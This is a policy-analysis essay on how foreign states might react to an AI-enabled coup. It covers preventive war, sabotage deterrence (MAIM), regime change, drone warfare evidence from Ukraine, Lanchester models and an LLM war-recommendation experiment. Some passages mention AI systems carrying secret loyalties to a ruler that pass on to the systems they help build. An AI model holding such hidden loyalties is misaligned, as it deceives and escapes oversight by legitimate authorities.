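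In the model, everyone knows p and d, but real governments can get them badly wrong. In 1904 Russia's leaders were almost certain that their forces would beat Japan's, while the Japanese chief of staff thought his side had an even chance if it attacked immediately. Fearon argues that Japan could not have corrected the Russians, because they would not have believed a mere announcement and Japan might have ruined its war plans by explaining them. An automated regime would have the same difficulty. Its ruler could prove how good his software was by demonstrating it, but his rivals could then study it for weaknesses.

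The model also leaves out the advantage of striking first. Fearon shows that no settlement is stable if striking first rather than second raises a state's chance of winning by more than the two sides' combined costs. With costs of 0.2 each, the difference would have to exceed 0.4. He doubts that first-strike advantages have often caused wars by themselves, even in 1914. But a cyberattack that disabled most of the other side's machines might create a difference that large.

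The model also doesn't explain why fighting would settle anything. Leventoğlu and Slantchev (2007) make this objection to the theory in general in *The Armed Peace*. The model simply assumes that the winner keeps the prize without further trouble.

Powell also says that a state may prefer to fight, even if its opponent is not growing stronger, when deterring that opponent forever would cost more than trying to eliminate the threat. If guarding the border costs 5 units a year and a war that is certain to succeed costs 40, eight years of guarding would cost as much as the war. If the ruler could keep an automated army at the border cheaply, a rival could face that yearly cost for decades.

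### A regime behind its rivals, level with them, or ahead

The example state starts out behind in AI. Suppose the distant power has an 80% chance of removing the ruler and expects to keep its lead. Then d is close to zero, and the distant power has no need to hurry. It would do better to demand concessions, which a weak ruler has good reason to grant. The neighbour has more cause for alarm, because the drones are on its border, but its chance of removing the ruler is probably below 60%. So probably neither state has reason enough to attack. That would change if the ruler bought or stole a much better AI model and the distant power began to expect its chances to fall by more than 0.2.

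A regime is more likely to provoke a preventive war if its AI is level with its rivals'. A larger state with equally good AI might have a 70% chance of victory. If it expected that chance to fall to 30%, attacking now would be worth 1.2 and waiting at most 1.1. The ruler might gain on his rivals by deploying new AI faster, but they could also gain on him, which would give them a reason to wait.

*An Economic Theory of War* (Monteiro and Debs, 2018) describes large and rapid economic shifts as "exceedingly rare". AI that did its own research might make them more common, and the historical rarity of preventive war would then be less reassuring.

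If the regime is already ahead of everyone, its rivals may have missed their chance. With a 30% chance of victory, attacking is worth only 0.4, less than even a modest concession in the first period. Fear of domination could still lead a rival to attack. Suppose that domination by the regime would do a rival extra harm h, which it suffers for certain if it waits but only in defeat if it attacks. It then attacks if 0.4 − 0.7h > 1 − h, or if h is greater than 2, which is more than the whole prize over both periods. A government that expected to be destroyed might well judge the harm to be that great. Patell and Guest (2026), in *Demonstrating Restraint*, warn that states in this position could accept even a risk of nuclear war. A rival confident that its nuclear weapons would survive an attack would have less to fear and might wait.

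### Sabotage instead of war

In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) expect states to sabotage any rival that tries to gain sole control of superintelligence, meaning AI vastly better than people at nearly all cognitive tasks. They call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, after the mutual assured destruction of nuclear deterrence. The attacks would start with covert sabotage and could escalate to open cyberattacks, physical strikes on data centres and wider hostilities. The prospect of having a project disrupted before it succeeds is supposed to discourage states from trying, whereas nuclear deterrence depends on the threat of retaliation.

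The proposal mainly concerns great powers such as the United States and China. A coup in the example state would not trigger it as long as the ruler's AI remained second-rate, but one in the leading AI country, or in a country close behind, might trigger it immediately.

Critics doubt that rivals would see the bid in time. Wildeford and Delaney, in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, point out that a state could hide data centres or spread the work among many of them, and that outsiders might misjudge even a project they could see. Fujimoto and Benz (2026), in *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks*, compare AI inspections with those under a Cold War missile treaty. Inspectors could tell a banned Soviet missile from a permitted one that looked identical by measuring the neutrons coming from it, but they have no comparable test for whether an AI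 system is dangerous.

Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, reply that the biggest data centres are too large and hot to bury easily, and that security at most AI companies is poor enough for spies to learn what they need. Hendrycks and Khoja also want states to demand inspections under threat of sabotage. *Refining MAIM* (2025), a critique from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, calls this circular because a state would need to detect a violation to make a credible threat, but would need the threat to get the inspections that detect violations.

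Rivals would also have to agree on what counts as a bid for dominance. Hendrycks and Khoja suggest fully automated AI research, in which a huge fleet of AIs designs the next generation without people. MIRI objects that this is about the last moment anyone could react, and that AI takes over research gradually, so a state may not cross the line on any particular day. Moving the line earlier also has a drawback. One researcher interviewed for *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026) said that the more concrete a red line is, the less it has to do with the danger that motivated it.

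Hendrycks and Khoja answer that vague red lines can still deter. American generals have hinted at a nuclear response to a sufficiently destructive cyberattack, and no rival has tested the threshold. They also think that automated research would take months or years to produce superintelligence, leaving time to act. A few months might be enough for a single great power with a plan but not for a coalition, since ECOWAS needed about six weeks to intervene even in the Gambia.

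The third worry is that sabotage would fail or escalate. According to MIRI, the Stuxnet computer worm, though considered a famous success, probably damaged only 11% of the Iranian centrifuges within its reach. MIRI also reports that in tabletop exercises the two sides often sabotage each other and carry on more slowly. Wildeford and Delaney note that American nuclear policy in 2018 left open a nuclear response to a severe cyberattack, which might deter the saboteur. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) adds that if better defences made covert sabotage impossible, only the threat of missile strikes would remain, and the arrangement would become dangerously unstable.

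Hendrycks and Khoja respond that these dangers come from the race for superintelligence and would exist without their proposal. They think an agreed series of escalating responses would at least give each side time to back down. They are probably right about where the danger comes from, but such a series helps only if the milder responses work, and MIRI gives good reasons to doubt that they do.

In *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, Delaney estimates probabilities for this argument, using China and the United States as the example. He gives a 70% chance that China will expect an American superintelligence to leave it nearly powerless. If it does, he gives a 60% chance that China delays American AI by at least six months through sabotage, and if that happens, a 60% chance that the United States backs down. The chance of all three is about 25%.

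The last of these figures might be too high after a coup. Delaney expects American leaders to back down partly because voters would rather avoid a world war, and a small regime would not answer to voters. The ruler might still back down to save himself, but he would be deciding alone, and he could lose control of the country if he gave up his AI.

He would also struggle to reassure his rivals. Patell and Guest examine how a leading state could convince others that it would not use its AI to destroy them. It could stake its reputation, build limits into its AI systems, let several institutions control their use, or place assets in escrow that it would lose if it broke its word. They doubt that any one of these measures would be enough, but think a combination might help if the rivals were unsure how much power AI would bring. Most of the measures work because other people can punish or stop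 a leader who changes his mind. A small regime would have nobody at home able to do so, so its rivals would fear it more than a democracy with the same lead and have more reason to act early.

### Who would run the country afterwards?

Foreign powers have a poor record of choosing other countries' governments. The political scientist Lindsey O'Rourke counted 64 covert American attempts during the Cold War, 25 of which replaced the government. Alexander Downes wrote in 2011 that more than 40% of countries where foreigners had imposed regime change had a civil war within ten years. That figure overstates the effect of intervention, because unstable countries attract it and some of them would have had a civil war anyway.

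Downes and Jonathan Monten found in 2013 that imposed regime change also usually failed to produce democracy, and that the exceptions were mostly countries that were already fairly rich and ethnically uniform. *Rival Military Intervention* (Masters, 2014) cites more encouraging research, including a 2006 study by Jeffrey Pickering and Emizet Kisangani, which found that interventions against a sitting government made countries more democratic, with effects visible ten years later. Masters expected better results when outsiders supported a united opposition that was ready to govern, as in Libya in 2011, than when they had to assemble a government themselves, as in Iraq, but his data showed no significant benefit.

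In the example state, intervening countries would have to assemble almost everything needed to keep order. A conventional government with one police officer for every 400 people would employ 25,000 of them, but this ruler would have replaced them with machines. A common rule of thumb for stabilising a country in turmoil is 20 soldiers or police for every thousand inhabitants, which comes to 200,000, nearly thirty times the force ECOWAS assigned to the Gambia. A peaceful population that was glad to see the ruler go might need far fewer.

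In May 2003 the American occupation authority in Iraq dissolved the army and dismissed senior members of the ruling party, and some of the men who lost their jobs joined the insurgency. In an automated state, the ruler would have dismissed his officials himself, perhaps years before an invasion. They might welcome the invaders and want their jobs back. If he fell within months of dismissing them, they could probably resume work. After ten years, many would have retired, and nobody younger would have learned to run the tax office or the courts.

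The invaders could switch off only the weapons and keep the civilian software running, so that people still received pensions and water. But they might not be able to trust that software, because the secret loyalties described in *AI-Enabled Coups* can pass from AI systems to the ones they help build. The software might still be working for the ousted ruler.

An intervening state might also be tempted to leave the automated weapons running. Downes and O'Rourke argued in 2016 that imposed leaders often disappoint their foreign backers because they must also satisfy people at home. A new leader with an automated police force would have much less need to do so. The intervening state could install a loyal client, and little would change for most of the population. This could make an attack more attractive to a cynical government and give other governments a reason to oppose it.

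A government that did intend to rebuild the country would have to weigh the expense before attacking. In the earlier example, the state has an 80% chance of victory now and 50% later. If whoever wins must also spend 0.4 on restoring order and administration, attacking now is worth 1.6 − 0.2 − 0.8 × 0.4 = 1.08, while waiting is worth up to 1 + 0.5 × 0.6 − 0.2 = 1.10. The expense of governing afterwards is therefore just enough to prevent an attack.

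## Would military robots make other states readier to intervene?

When Laurent Gbagbo refused to leave office in Côte d'Ivoire, Nigeria held back partly because it did not want to risk its soldiers. A government that could send robots instead would have one less reason to stay out. The United Nations' disarmament research institute warned that armed drones may lower the political threshold for using force, because they make force look less risky to the state using them (UNIDIR, 2023).

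In *AI-Powered Autonomous Weapons Risk Geopolitical Instability and Threaten AI Research* (2024), Simmons-Edler, Badman and colleagues extend this casualty argument to weapons that choose and attack targets with little or no human control. They argue that leaders will find it politically easier to invade a much weaker state if fewer of their own soldiers will die. Between states of equal strength, they expect more small clashes, some of which could grow into larger wars. Even on their generous assumption that the weapons kill no more civilians than soldiers would, total deaths would rise by half if robots halved the deaths in each war but made wars three times as common. Better engineering would not help, because more capable weapons are more tempting to use.

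A greater readiness to fight could also do some good. Walsh and Schulzke (2015) mention in *The Ethics of Drone Strikes* that it might make humanitarian interventions easier. Plotters might also decide against an AI-enabled coup if they expected other states to respond quickly.

### Cheaper wars that settle less

In *Blood and robots*, Gartzke (2019) agrees that wars will become more frequent as machines replace soldiers, but expects them to be less decisive. States often fight because they disagree about who would win and how much each side is willing to suffer. In ordinary fighting, both sides gradually learn the answers and can then make a deal. A battle between robots shows whose robots are better, but it reveals much less about what either government would sacrifice, because neither has risked what it values most. Sending robots may even suggest weak commitment, because the state might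 not have intervened if it had needed to send people.

The weaker side would also change how it fights. Gartzke expects that if it cannot reach any soldiers on the battlefield, it will avoid battle and attack the stronger side's leaders, supplies, allies and civilians. Destroying machines achieves little when the owner can replace them, whereas the Somali warlord Mohamed Farrah Aidid got the United States to leave Mogadishu by killing 18 Americans.

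This prediction only partly fits a small regime. In Gartzke's account, the weaker side keeps resisting after losing the open battle, often because it is defending its homeland. The ruler of the example state has ten aides, and few others would have reason to fight for him once his drones were gone. A war against him could therefore be more decisive than one against a popular government with the same weapons.

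It would also matter whether the outside state tried to take the country or only to pressure its ruler. Gartzke points out that about six weeks of bombing Iraq in early 1991 wrecked many of Saddam Hussein's palaces but didn't make him leave Kuwait. A ruler under bombardment can hold out and build more robots. So Gartzke thinks defeating an enemy's robots is worth little unless the winner also captures or destroys the factories that make them. An invader that took the capital and the factories would not need the ruler's agreement.

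Robots would save fewer lives if the intervening state had to send people to keep order after such a victory. By the usual rule of thumb, keeping order in the example state could take as many as 200,000 people, and anyone who resented the occupation could attack them. The intervening state could use robots for the occupation too, but Simmons-Edler and colleagues think human soldiers make an occupation more humane and show a commitment to the laws of war.

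### What surveys and wargames show

The casualty argument holds only if people are more willing to support a war fought by machines and governments act on that support. The evidence about the public is better than the evidence about governments.

Walsh and Schulzke recruited more than 3,000 Americans through an online labour market in early 2015. Each read one of 12 invented news stories about a planned American attack in Yemen, with about 300 people per story. Each story described an attack by drones, piloted aircraft or ground troops for one of four purposes: fighting terrorists, punishing a state that threatened oil shipments, stopping mass killings, or saving a foreign government from violent overthrow. The drone stories stated that no American military personnel would be at risk.

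Readers expected the fewest military casualties from drones and the most from ground troops. They supported drone attacks most and ground attacks least, except that they did not favour drones over piloted aircraft for humanitarian missions. But the differences were small. Average support stayed between "somewhat disapprove" and "somewhat approve", and replacing ground troops with drones changed it by about as much as the difference between men and women. Walsh and Schulzke concluded that drones might tip a closely divided public towards war but would rarely make an unpopular war popular. Readers were also less willing to use force to save a foreign government, the purpose closest to reversing a coup, than to fight terrorists.

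Even this small effect may not come from the drones themselves, because readers may have assumed that a government chooses drones when a mission would be especially dangerous for troops. When later researchers told people that the choice had depended on the weather, support for drones and for ground troops did not differ. In Italy, Poland and Germany, people also preferred drone strikes, but telling them that drones protect soldiers made no significant difference.

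RAND's *Do Robots Lure Us to War?* (2026), a doctoral dissertation completed in 2023, studied Russian opinion and found that robots had no significant effect on support for a military intervention. Moral arguments had the most influence. The dissertation also uses game theory to model a confrontation between major powers over a third country. In the model, autonomous weapons can make war more likely by improving the chance of success, lowering the economic cost or increasing the political benefits of fighting. None of these effects is certain, but the first two do not depend on public opinion, so a government might become readier to intervene even if public opinion did not change.

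The public may also object to the machines. *Beyond Killer Robots* (Jungherr, Schlude and Rauchfleisch, 2026) reports a January 2026 survey of 9,000 people in nine countries, including China and the United States. Most people did not reject military AI in general, but in every country support was lowest for fully autonomous lethal force. A leader who promised an invasion without casualties might therefore gain less support than he hoped, particularly if the robots chose their own targets. Respondents were not asked to weigh their dislike of such weapons against the lives of their own soldiers, so the net effect is unclear.

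In *Remote Controlled Restraint*, the political scientist Erik Lin-Greenberg (2019) combined surveys and wargames with histories of American and Israeli drone use to study how officials and officers behave. He found that drones lead states to start military operations more often, but that these operations are less likely to escalate. In October 2015, for example, Turkey shot down a Russian drone and Russia publicly ignored it. A month later Turkey shot down a crewed Russian jet, and Russia bombed Turkish-backed rebels in Syria and imposed sanctions.

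Lin-Greenberg (2022), in *Wargame of Drones*, tested whether losing a drone provokes a milder response than losing a crewed aircraft. He randomly divided 28 people with military experience into seven teams and gave each team 30 minutes to plan a response after an invented country shot down an American reconnaissance aircraft. All three teams that lost a crewed plane and its four crew members recommended military strikes, while none of the four teams that lost a drone did. One drone team agreed that "we are not going to war over a Predator". Seven games are too few for statistics, but in a survey of 158 American officers, respondents also chose milder responses to the loss of a drone than to the loss of a crewed aircraft, even when the pilot survived.

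These games were about retaliation, not the decision to start a war, but they suggest that a state could send drones against a small regime, lose some and leave without much pressure to do more. That would make an operation easier to start and easier to abandon. The ruler might also be quicker to shoot at the drones. In another wargame, Lin-Greenberg found that players were more willing to attack drones when they did not expect retaliation.

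The ruler might react less calmly to losing machines than Lin-Greenberg's teams did, because his drones keep him in power, while the teams had lost one unarmed aircraft far from home. Lin-Greenberg expects restraint to weaken as losses mount, and sooner in states with small fleets.

### A wider gap between strong and weak states

Sterbenz and Trager (2019), in *Autonomous Weapons and Coercive Threats*, argue that the effect depends on how much damage the target can do in return. In their model, as in the earlier examples, a state fights if its chance of winning times the value of the prize exceeds its cost of war, c. Autonomous weapons reduce the cost of sending a force abroad. If the target can hurt only that force, c falls sharply, and the strong state becomes willing to fight over matters it used to ignore. If the target can do heavy damage to the attacker's own society, c stays high however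 few soldiers the attacker sends. The extreme case is a nuclear power, whose missiles are just as dangerous to an enemy with an army of robots as to one with an army of soldiers.

Autonomous weapons therefore widen the gap between unequal states but change little between equals. Two states are equals here if each can badly hurt the other, even if only one has autonomous weapons. Sterbenz and Trager warn, however, that even between equals, fast autonomous weapons could make a disabling first strike more attractive, and that governments might respond by building weapons that can retaliate after the government itself is gone.

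Military robots also affect the way strong states make threats. A threat is most convincing when it comes with a step that a bluffing state would not take, which is why states mobilise armies or station small groups of troops where an attack would kill them. If a state can fight with few losses, moving some drones to the border may be enough, because the target knows that the state would lose little by attacking. But a very strong state has trouble persuading others through private diplomacy, which usually works because making a demand carries some risk. Sterbenz and Trager expect such states to rely more on a reputation for carrying out their threats. This could cause more wars, since the strong state must sometimes fight to keep its reputation and the weak one may resist to protect its own.

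The example state would be in a different position towards each of its two possible opponents. Its drones can reach the neighbour's towns, while the distant power is out of their range. Suppose for now that the ruler has no other way to hurt the distant power at home, and that neither opponent is willing to attack with human soldiers:

| | Distant power | Neighbour |
|---|---|---|
| Value of removing the ruler | 25 | 60 |
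| Chance of success | 80% | 50% |
| Losses among the attacking force | 30 | 10 |
| Damage at home | 0 | 30 |
| Expected gain with soldiers | 20 − 30 = −10 | 30 − 40 = −10 |
| Expected gain if robots halve the losses of the attacking force | 20 − 15 = 5 | 30 − 35 = −5 |

Robots make the distant power willing to attack, but the neighbour remains unwilling, although it cares more about removing the ruler. The neighbour would first need a way to protect its towns, or an ally that could fight from further away. In the preventive-war model, the losses from fighting often cancelled out, but they matter here because neither state was willing to fight before robots reduced them.

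The ruler would also know that the distant power was now willing to attack, and might offer concessions that made an attack unnecessary. Sterbenz and Trager expect states with these weapons to make more threats over minor issues, so the example state might face demands about its trade or mines long before anyone invaded to restore the old government.

### What a language model recommended

Armed forces already use general-purpose AI to support operations, and a government might also ask it whether to intervene. In *The Prompt War*, Chupilkin (2025) tested how a language model would answer in five invented crises: a preventive attack on a state suspected of rebuilding its weapons, a humanitarian air campaign, a war over a sphere of influence, an attack on a breakaway island, and the defence of a partner. Chupilkin told the model to act as the country's leader and answer on a scale from 0 (definitely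 not invading) to 100 (definitely invading).

Chupilkin varied seven facts about each of five crises, giving each fact a high or a low value. This made 128 versions of each crisis and 640 in all. He ran every version 100 times on OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini, which produced 64,000 answers. The average score was 35, and about a fifth of the answers were above 50.

| Change in the description | Average change in score |
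|---|---|
| Domestic support of 65% instead of 25% | +26 |
| Chance of quick victory at least 70% instead of at most 30% | +23 |
| Universal instead of limited condemnation abroad | −9 |
| At least 10,000 military deaths in the first month instead of at most 1,000 | −8 |
| Loss of at least 5% of GDP instead of at most 2% | −7 |
| At least 10,000 civilian deaths in the first month instead of at most 5,000 | −6 |
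| Opportunity closing soon instead of stable for a year | +1 |

Fewer deaths among the invading troops therefore made the model only slightly more likely to choose invasion. If robots also increased public support or the chance of victory, their total effect on the model's answers could be much larger. The experiment cannot show whether robots would do either, because Chupilkin set each fact independently of the others.

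He also ran the sphere-of-influence crisis on four other models. The results seem to vary more than he suggested when he called them remarkably consistent. The average score was 2 for GPT-4o and 39 for Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 3.5. A better chance of victory lowered Claude's score by 8 points, while high military deaths lowered it by 17 and a closing opportunity raised it by 19. A government consulting only one of these models would have received very different advice depending on which it chose.

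The experiment shows that small changes in a briefing can greatly change a model's recommendation, so whoever writes the briefing has a lot of influence. It is weak evidence of what governments will do. AI companies have since released far more capable models, and an official would probably ask for reasons and alternatives instead of one number. The description also included the chance of victory, which is one of the hardest things for any adviser to estimate. None of the five crises involved robots or a coup.

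### When the defender has robots too

Most of this evidence is about drones used against people. A regime of a few rulers would have its own automated forces, which could destroy many of the intervener's machines. The intervener might save its soldiers' lives but still lose money, equipment and prestige.

The distant power's expected gain of 5 units would disappear if it lost another 5 units' worth of machines, or if its chance of success fell from 80% to 60%, since 0.6 × 25 − 15 = 0. States that would intervene only if they had robots are by definition those that just barely find it worthwhile, so the ruler might need to destroy only a modest number of their machines to change their minds. Gartzke similarly says that destroying equipment can defeat a power that is only marginally committed to winning.

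Governments seem to tolerate losing machines fairly well. When Iran shot down an American drone worth $130 million in 2019, President Trump stressed that nobody had been in it, and the United States responded with a cyberattack instead of an air strike. Simmons-Edler and colleagues report that the Valkyrie, an uncrewed American combat aircraft, costs $2 million to $5 million, so losing a thousand would cost $2 billion to $5 billion. No aircrew would die, and a rich country could afford the loss, but many of the example state's neighbours probably could not.

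Prestige could shorten or prolong the war. A great power whose robots kept losing would have a reason to stop early, because the losses would reveal the robots' weaknesses to its other rivals. But it might also keep fighting for fear that leaving would make its next threat less believable. Even the wargame teams that had lost only a drone worried that doing nothing would cast doubt on American resolve, and they responded with diplomatic protests and shows of force.

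Robots should therefore matter most where the expected deaths of soldiers are the main reason for staying out. They would matter less for a short raid by a strong state, which can already keep its losses low with crewed aircraft, as the United States did in Caracas in 2026. An invasion puts many more soldiers at risk for longer, so replacing them with robots would save more lives, but it would also expose more machines to the ruler's defences.

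## Could automated defences stop an invasion?

An invader would have to get past the ruler's machines before it could occupy territory, and if the machines looked capable enough, outside states might never try. Dictators have often been bad at this kind of deterrence, known as deterrence by denial, because the armies they trust tend to fight poorly, but an army of machines might be both trustworthy and effective.

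### Why dictators weaken their own armies

Officers who can plan a complicated attack on a neighbouring country can also plan one on the presidential palace. Rulers who fear this coup-proof their armies, usually in ways that make them worse at ordinary war. Talmadge (2016), in *Different Threats, Different Militaries*, compares four practices in armies built for these two purposes:

| | Army built to win wars | Army built not to rebel |
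|---|---|---|
| Promotion | By merit | By loyalty, with capable officers sometimes punished |
| Training | Frequent and realistic, with different units together | Restricted |
| Command | One clear chain, with discretion for officers in the field | Centralised and convoluted |
| Information | Shared between units and with the government | Withheld |

Saddam Hussein's Iraq fits the right-hand column. *Coup-proofing and civil war* (Sudduth 2016) describes how he promoted officers for loyalty, sometimes punished good ones, limited how much commanders could train together and talk to each other, and had his intelligence services watch them. His army showed little ability to carry out complex operations against Iran in the 1980s or the American-led coalition in 1991. But *The Dictator's Army* (Talmadge 2015) points out that some dictators' armies fight very well. North Vietnam's army came close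 to the left-hand column because the country's leaders had less reason to fear a coup.

Statistical studies also link coup-proofing to worse performance in war. Pilster and Böhmelt (2011), in *Coup-Proofing and Military Effectiveness in Interstate Wars, 1967–99*, found that the more a country coup-proofed relative to its opponent, the worse it did on the battlefield. Narang and Talmadge (2018), in *Civil-military Pathologies and Defeat in War*, found that coup-proofing regimes were substantially less likely to win wars, even after allowing for their material strength and type of government.

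According to Chicago Policy Review's *Healthy Civilian-Military Affairs*, a summary of that study, armies that excluded officers for reasons other than merit were three times as likely to lose. Every such army lost within six months, but a result that uniform probably rests on a small number of wars. Armies heavily involved in running their own countries lost at nearly three times the rate of others. However, neither political indoctrination nor the existence of paramilitary forces made a significant difference, so some kinds of coup-proofing may do little to weaken an army. The studies can't fully separate the effects of coup-proofing from those of the political divisions that make rulers fear coups.

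*Recouping after Coup-Proofing* argues that rulers with weak armies compensate by forming alliances and pursuing chemical, biological or nuclear weapons. Both are ways to deter an attack without having to defeat it on the ground.

### An army that cannot mutiny

Replacing soldiers with machines already seems to make rulers a little safer. *Increased army mechanization reduces the risk of a coup d'état* reports that armies with more tanks and armoured vehicles per soldier face a lower risk of coups. Paine, in *Reframing the Guardianship Dilemma*, notes that an army can betray a dictator by overthrowing him or by declining to defend him against an uprising. Full automation would protect rulers much more than mechanization does, because machines that obeyed only the ruler would do neither.

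He could then adopt most of the measures in the table's left-hand column without risk. He could choose the software that fought best, run joint exercises every day, and let every drone and robot share what it detected.

Commanding the machines would be harder. A machine that can decide when to fire, and keep fighting after losing contact, is more useful in battle but more dangerous if somebody else gains control of it. A ruler who feared that his engineers had built in the secret loyalties described in *AI-Enabled Coups* might make every machine depend on orders from one place. An enemy could then stop the whole force by destroying that place or cutting its links to the machines.

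Identical machines also share the same faults. Suppose an outside state has a 30% chance of finding a flaw that disables every robot running a given program. If all 5,000 of the example state's robots run that program, the ruler has a 30% chance of losing all of them. If he divides them equally among three unrelated programs, each with the same 30% risk, the chance of losing them all falls to 0.3³, or about 3%. But the chance of losing at least a third of them rises to 1 − 0.7³, or about 66%. The three groups might also coordinate badly in battle, like the rival forces that dictators set up to watch each other and prevent coups.

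Coup-proofing would therefore probably weaken an automated force less than it weakened the armies of earlier dictators. The ruler would still give up some fighting strength, but to guard against hackers and engineers rather than officers.

### How far can quality make up for numbers?

The English engineer Frederick Lanchester published a simple model of attrition during the First World War. It assumes that every unit can see and shoot at the enemy, so each side's losses depend on how many enemy units are firing and how good they are. Let A be the number of attackers, D the number of defenders, and e the effectiveness of one defender compared with one attacker. Over a short time, the attackers lose units in proportion to e × D, and the defenders in proportion to A. It follows that

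e × D² − A²

stays the same throughout the battle. The defenders win if it is positive and lose if it is negative. This is called the square law, because numbers count squared while effectiveness does not.

Suppose a distant power lands 10,000 identical ground robots in the example state. The ruler has 5,000 robots and keeps 1,000 to guard the capital and the computing sites, so he can send 4,000 to meet them. To match the invading force, each of his robots must be (10,000 ÷ 4,000)² = 6.25 times as effective as an attacking one. The 2.5-to-1 ratio is squared because the larger force also concentrates more fire on each opponent and loses fewer of its own units.

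His prospects improve if the attackers arrive in two waves of 5,000 and he can defeat the first before the second lands. The two waves together have a strength of 5,000² + 5,000² = 50 million, instead of 10,000² = 100 million. The defenders' 4,000² is 16 million, so they need to be only 50 ÷ 16 = 3.125 times as effective. After destroying the first wave, they would have about 2,830 robots left, just enough to fight the second to a draw.

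| Number of equal waves | Effectiveness each defender needs |
|---|---|
| 1 | 6.25 |
| 2 | 3.125 |
| 5 | 1.25 |
| 10 | 0.625 |

A mountain road, a river crossing or a small port could help the ruler a great deal by forcing the attackers to come a few at a time. If they came in ten waves, he could hold out with worse robots than the invader's.

The law assumes that units aim at targets they can see. If they fire blindly into an area instead, a larger force also gives the enemy more to hit, so a force's strength grows in proportion to its numbers rather than to their square. The 4,000 defenders would then need to be only 2.5 times as effective. The law also leaves out cover, surprise, supply, reinforcements and the possibility that one side retreats. An early test found that the law fitted American losses on Iwo Jima in 1945 well, but later studies found that it fitted the battles of Kursk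 and the Ardennes poorly.

The law also doesn't suit drones that explode on their targets, because each is used up by its first attack, whereas a tank that destroys another tank can keep fighting. The number of attackers these drones can stop depends on how many drones there are and what share of them hit something. If the example state's 100,000 drones are mostly of this kind, and one in twenty kills or disables an attacker, the whole stock can stop 5,000 attackers, a quarter of an invading force of 20,000 soldiers. If jamming and decoys cut the rate to one in a hundred, the stock can stop only 1,000, or a twentieth of the force.

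### What drones have done to ground attack in Ukraine

Ukraine provides by far the best evidence on how drones affect an invasion. The front is more than 700 miles long and has barely moved in four years. NPR's *Drones buzz overhead, troops hunker underground in Ukraine's hellish kill zone* (2026) describes a "kill zone" about 10 to 20 miles wide on each side of the front, where drones quickly find and attack anything that moves. A Ukrainian officer described a group of soldiers who took four hours to walk one kilometre through it because they had to hide whenever they heard a drone. Night is even more dangerous because the drones' thermal cameras pick up body heat.

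NPR reports that the vast majority of casualties occur inside this zone. In early 2025 a senior Ukrainian member of parliament attributed about 70% of casualties on both sides to drones. Russia and Ukraine have both increased drone production since then. Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelenskyy, says the country will make 10 million drones in 2026, and NPR reports that Russia is expected to make more than 7 million.

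A thin line of soldiers can hold ground if drones support it. Rob Lee, an analyst who lives in Ukraine, told NPR that in many places Ukraine has fewer than ten soldiers per mile, hiding underground in groups of two to four. Their main job is to report Russian movements to drone crews behind them, who do the killing. At that density, a 100-mile border would need fewer than 1,000 infantry.

Spotting is probably the easiest of these soldiers' jobs to automate, since cameras and microphones could do much of it. Other jobs still take many people. Drone crews work in and around the kill zone, and one sergeant who left the army in May had commanded 26 of them.

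Ground robots mostly carry things. Ukraine's monthly supply and evacuation missions by robot more than tripled between January and August 2026, according to Meanwhile in Ukraine's *Ukraine’s ground robots are becoming a manpower strategy* (2026). *Ukraine’s Ground Robots and the Economics of Survival* (Bidochko, 2026) reports that combat makes up only 2% of robot tasks in one leading brigade. Losses are heavy. Ukraine lost six robots trying to fetch one soldier trapped near Russian positions for 33 days, before a seventh brought him back alive. Those losses were worthwhile for an army short of people, but they show how quickly a force of 5,000 could shrink.

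Operation Vivaldi, a Ukrainian counteroffensive near Lyman between March and October 2026, is more encouraging for an invader. The defenders here were Russian, with fortifications, minefields and drones of their own. In *Zoria (2026), in *Vivaldi counteroffensive advanced after Ukraine took Russia's drones out of the fight*

Analysts at the Institute for the Study of War, an American think tank, noted that armoured vehicles reached heavy Russian fortifications without coming under drone attack. They took this as a sign that Ukraine had already gained the upper hand over Russia's drones.

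*Armored assaults aren't dead* (Axe, 2026) reports that robots cleared mines and blew up bunkers, but soldiers still had to ride in and hold the ground. In July, a large Ukrainian drone carried a ground robot into battle by air. For *Inside Ukraine's secret counteroffensive in heavily fortified Donbas*, Terajima (2026) interviewed a soldier who had crossed a minefield and a river under artillery fire before a swarm of drones began hunting him. He was convinced the drones would kill him.

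Ukraine's advance was slow. *Ukraine blocks Russia from outflanking its fortress cities in Donbas* (Stanovych, 2026) gives the Ukrainian figure of 277 square kilometres retaken, while *Ukraine Counterattacked Under A Blanket Of Air Power* (Axe, 2026) gives only about 88 square kilometres (34 square miles). Suppose an invader of the example state needed a corridor 10 kilometres wide to a capital 50 kilometres from the border. It would arrive after about a year at the faster rate and after more than three years at the slower one. But Russia could keep sending new drones and soldiers to the front, and the example state's ruler might not be able to.

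### Is it the drones or the skill?

Some scholars think drones matter less than the way armies use them. Stephen Biddle argued in his 2004 book *Military Power* that armies survive modern firepower by spreading out, using cover, and combining infantry, armour and artillery so that each protects the others. In *Back in the Trenches* (2023), he applied this argument to Ukraine. Ukraine's attack near Kharkiv in 2022 broke through thinly held Russian lines, while its 2023 offensive stalled against deep, well-prepared ones. Both sides had drones both times, so he thought drones could not explain the difference.

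Antonio Calcara and colleagues reached a similar view in *Why Drones Have Not Revolutionized War* (2022), which covers fighting in Syria, Libya and Nagorno-Karabakh. They describe air warfare as a contest between hiding and finding. Drones did well against forces that hid badly or had poor air defences, but they were vulnerable themselves and needed support from skilled people and other weapons.

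Later fighting has weakened part of this case. Drones have since created a zone 10 to 20 miles deep in which vehicles can hardly move, which they had not done in 2022. Cover and dispersal still save lives, but an army that must disperse this much has trouble gathering enough force to attack.

*Ukraine's 3rd Army Corps took the lessons of the failed 2023 counteroffensive* (Axe, 2026) credits the corps with advancing a kilometre at a time under drone and air cover, unlike the large push of 2023. The corps added robots to combined-arms tactics. *Robots won't replace armored vehicles, says Ukrainian company that builds both* (Mukhina, 2026) reports that the manufacturer considers robots and armoured vehicles complements, though it has an interest in selling both.

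The sceptics' argument implies that inexperience could weaken a small regime's defences. Ukraine's units learned their methods over years of war, with heavy losses. The ruler's software could copy those methods if he could get the data, and it could pass each lesson to every machine at once. But he might never have tested it against an enemy trying to mislead it.

### The plans for Taiwan

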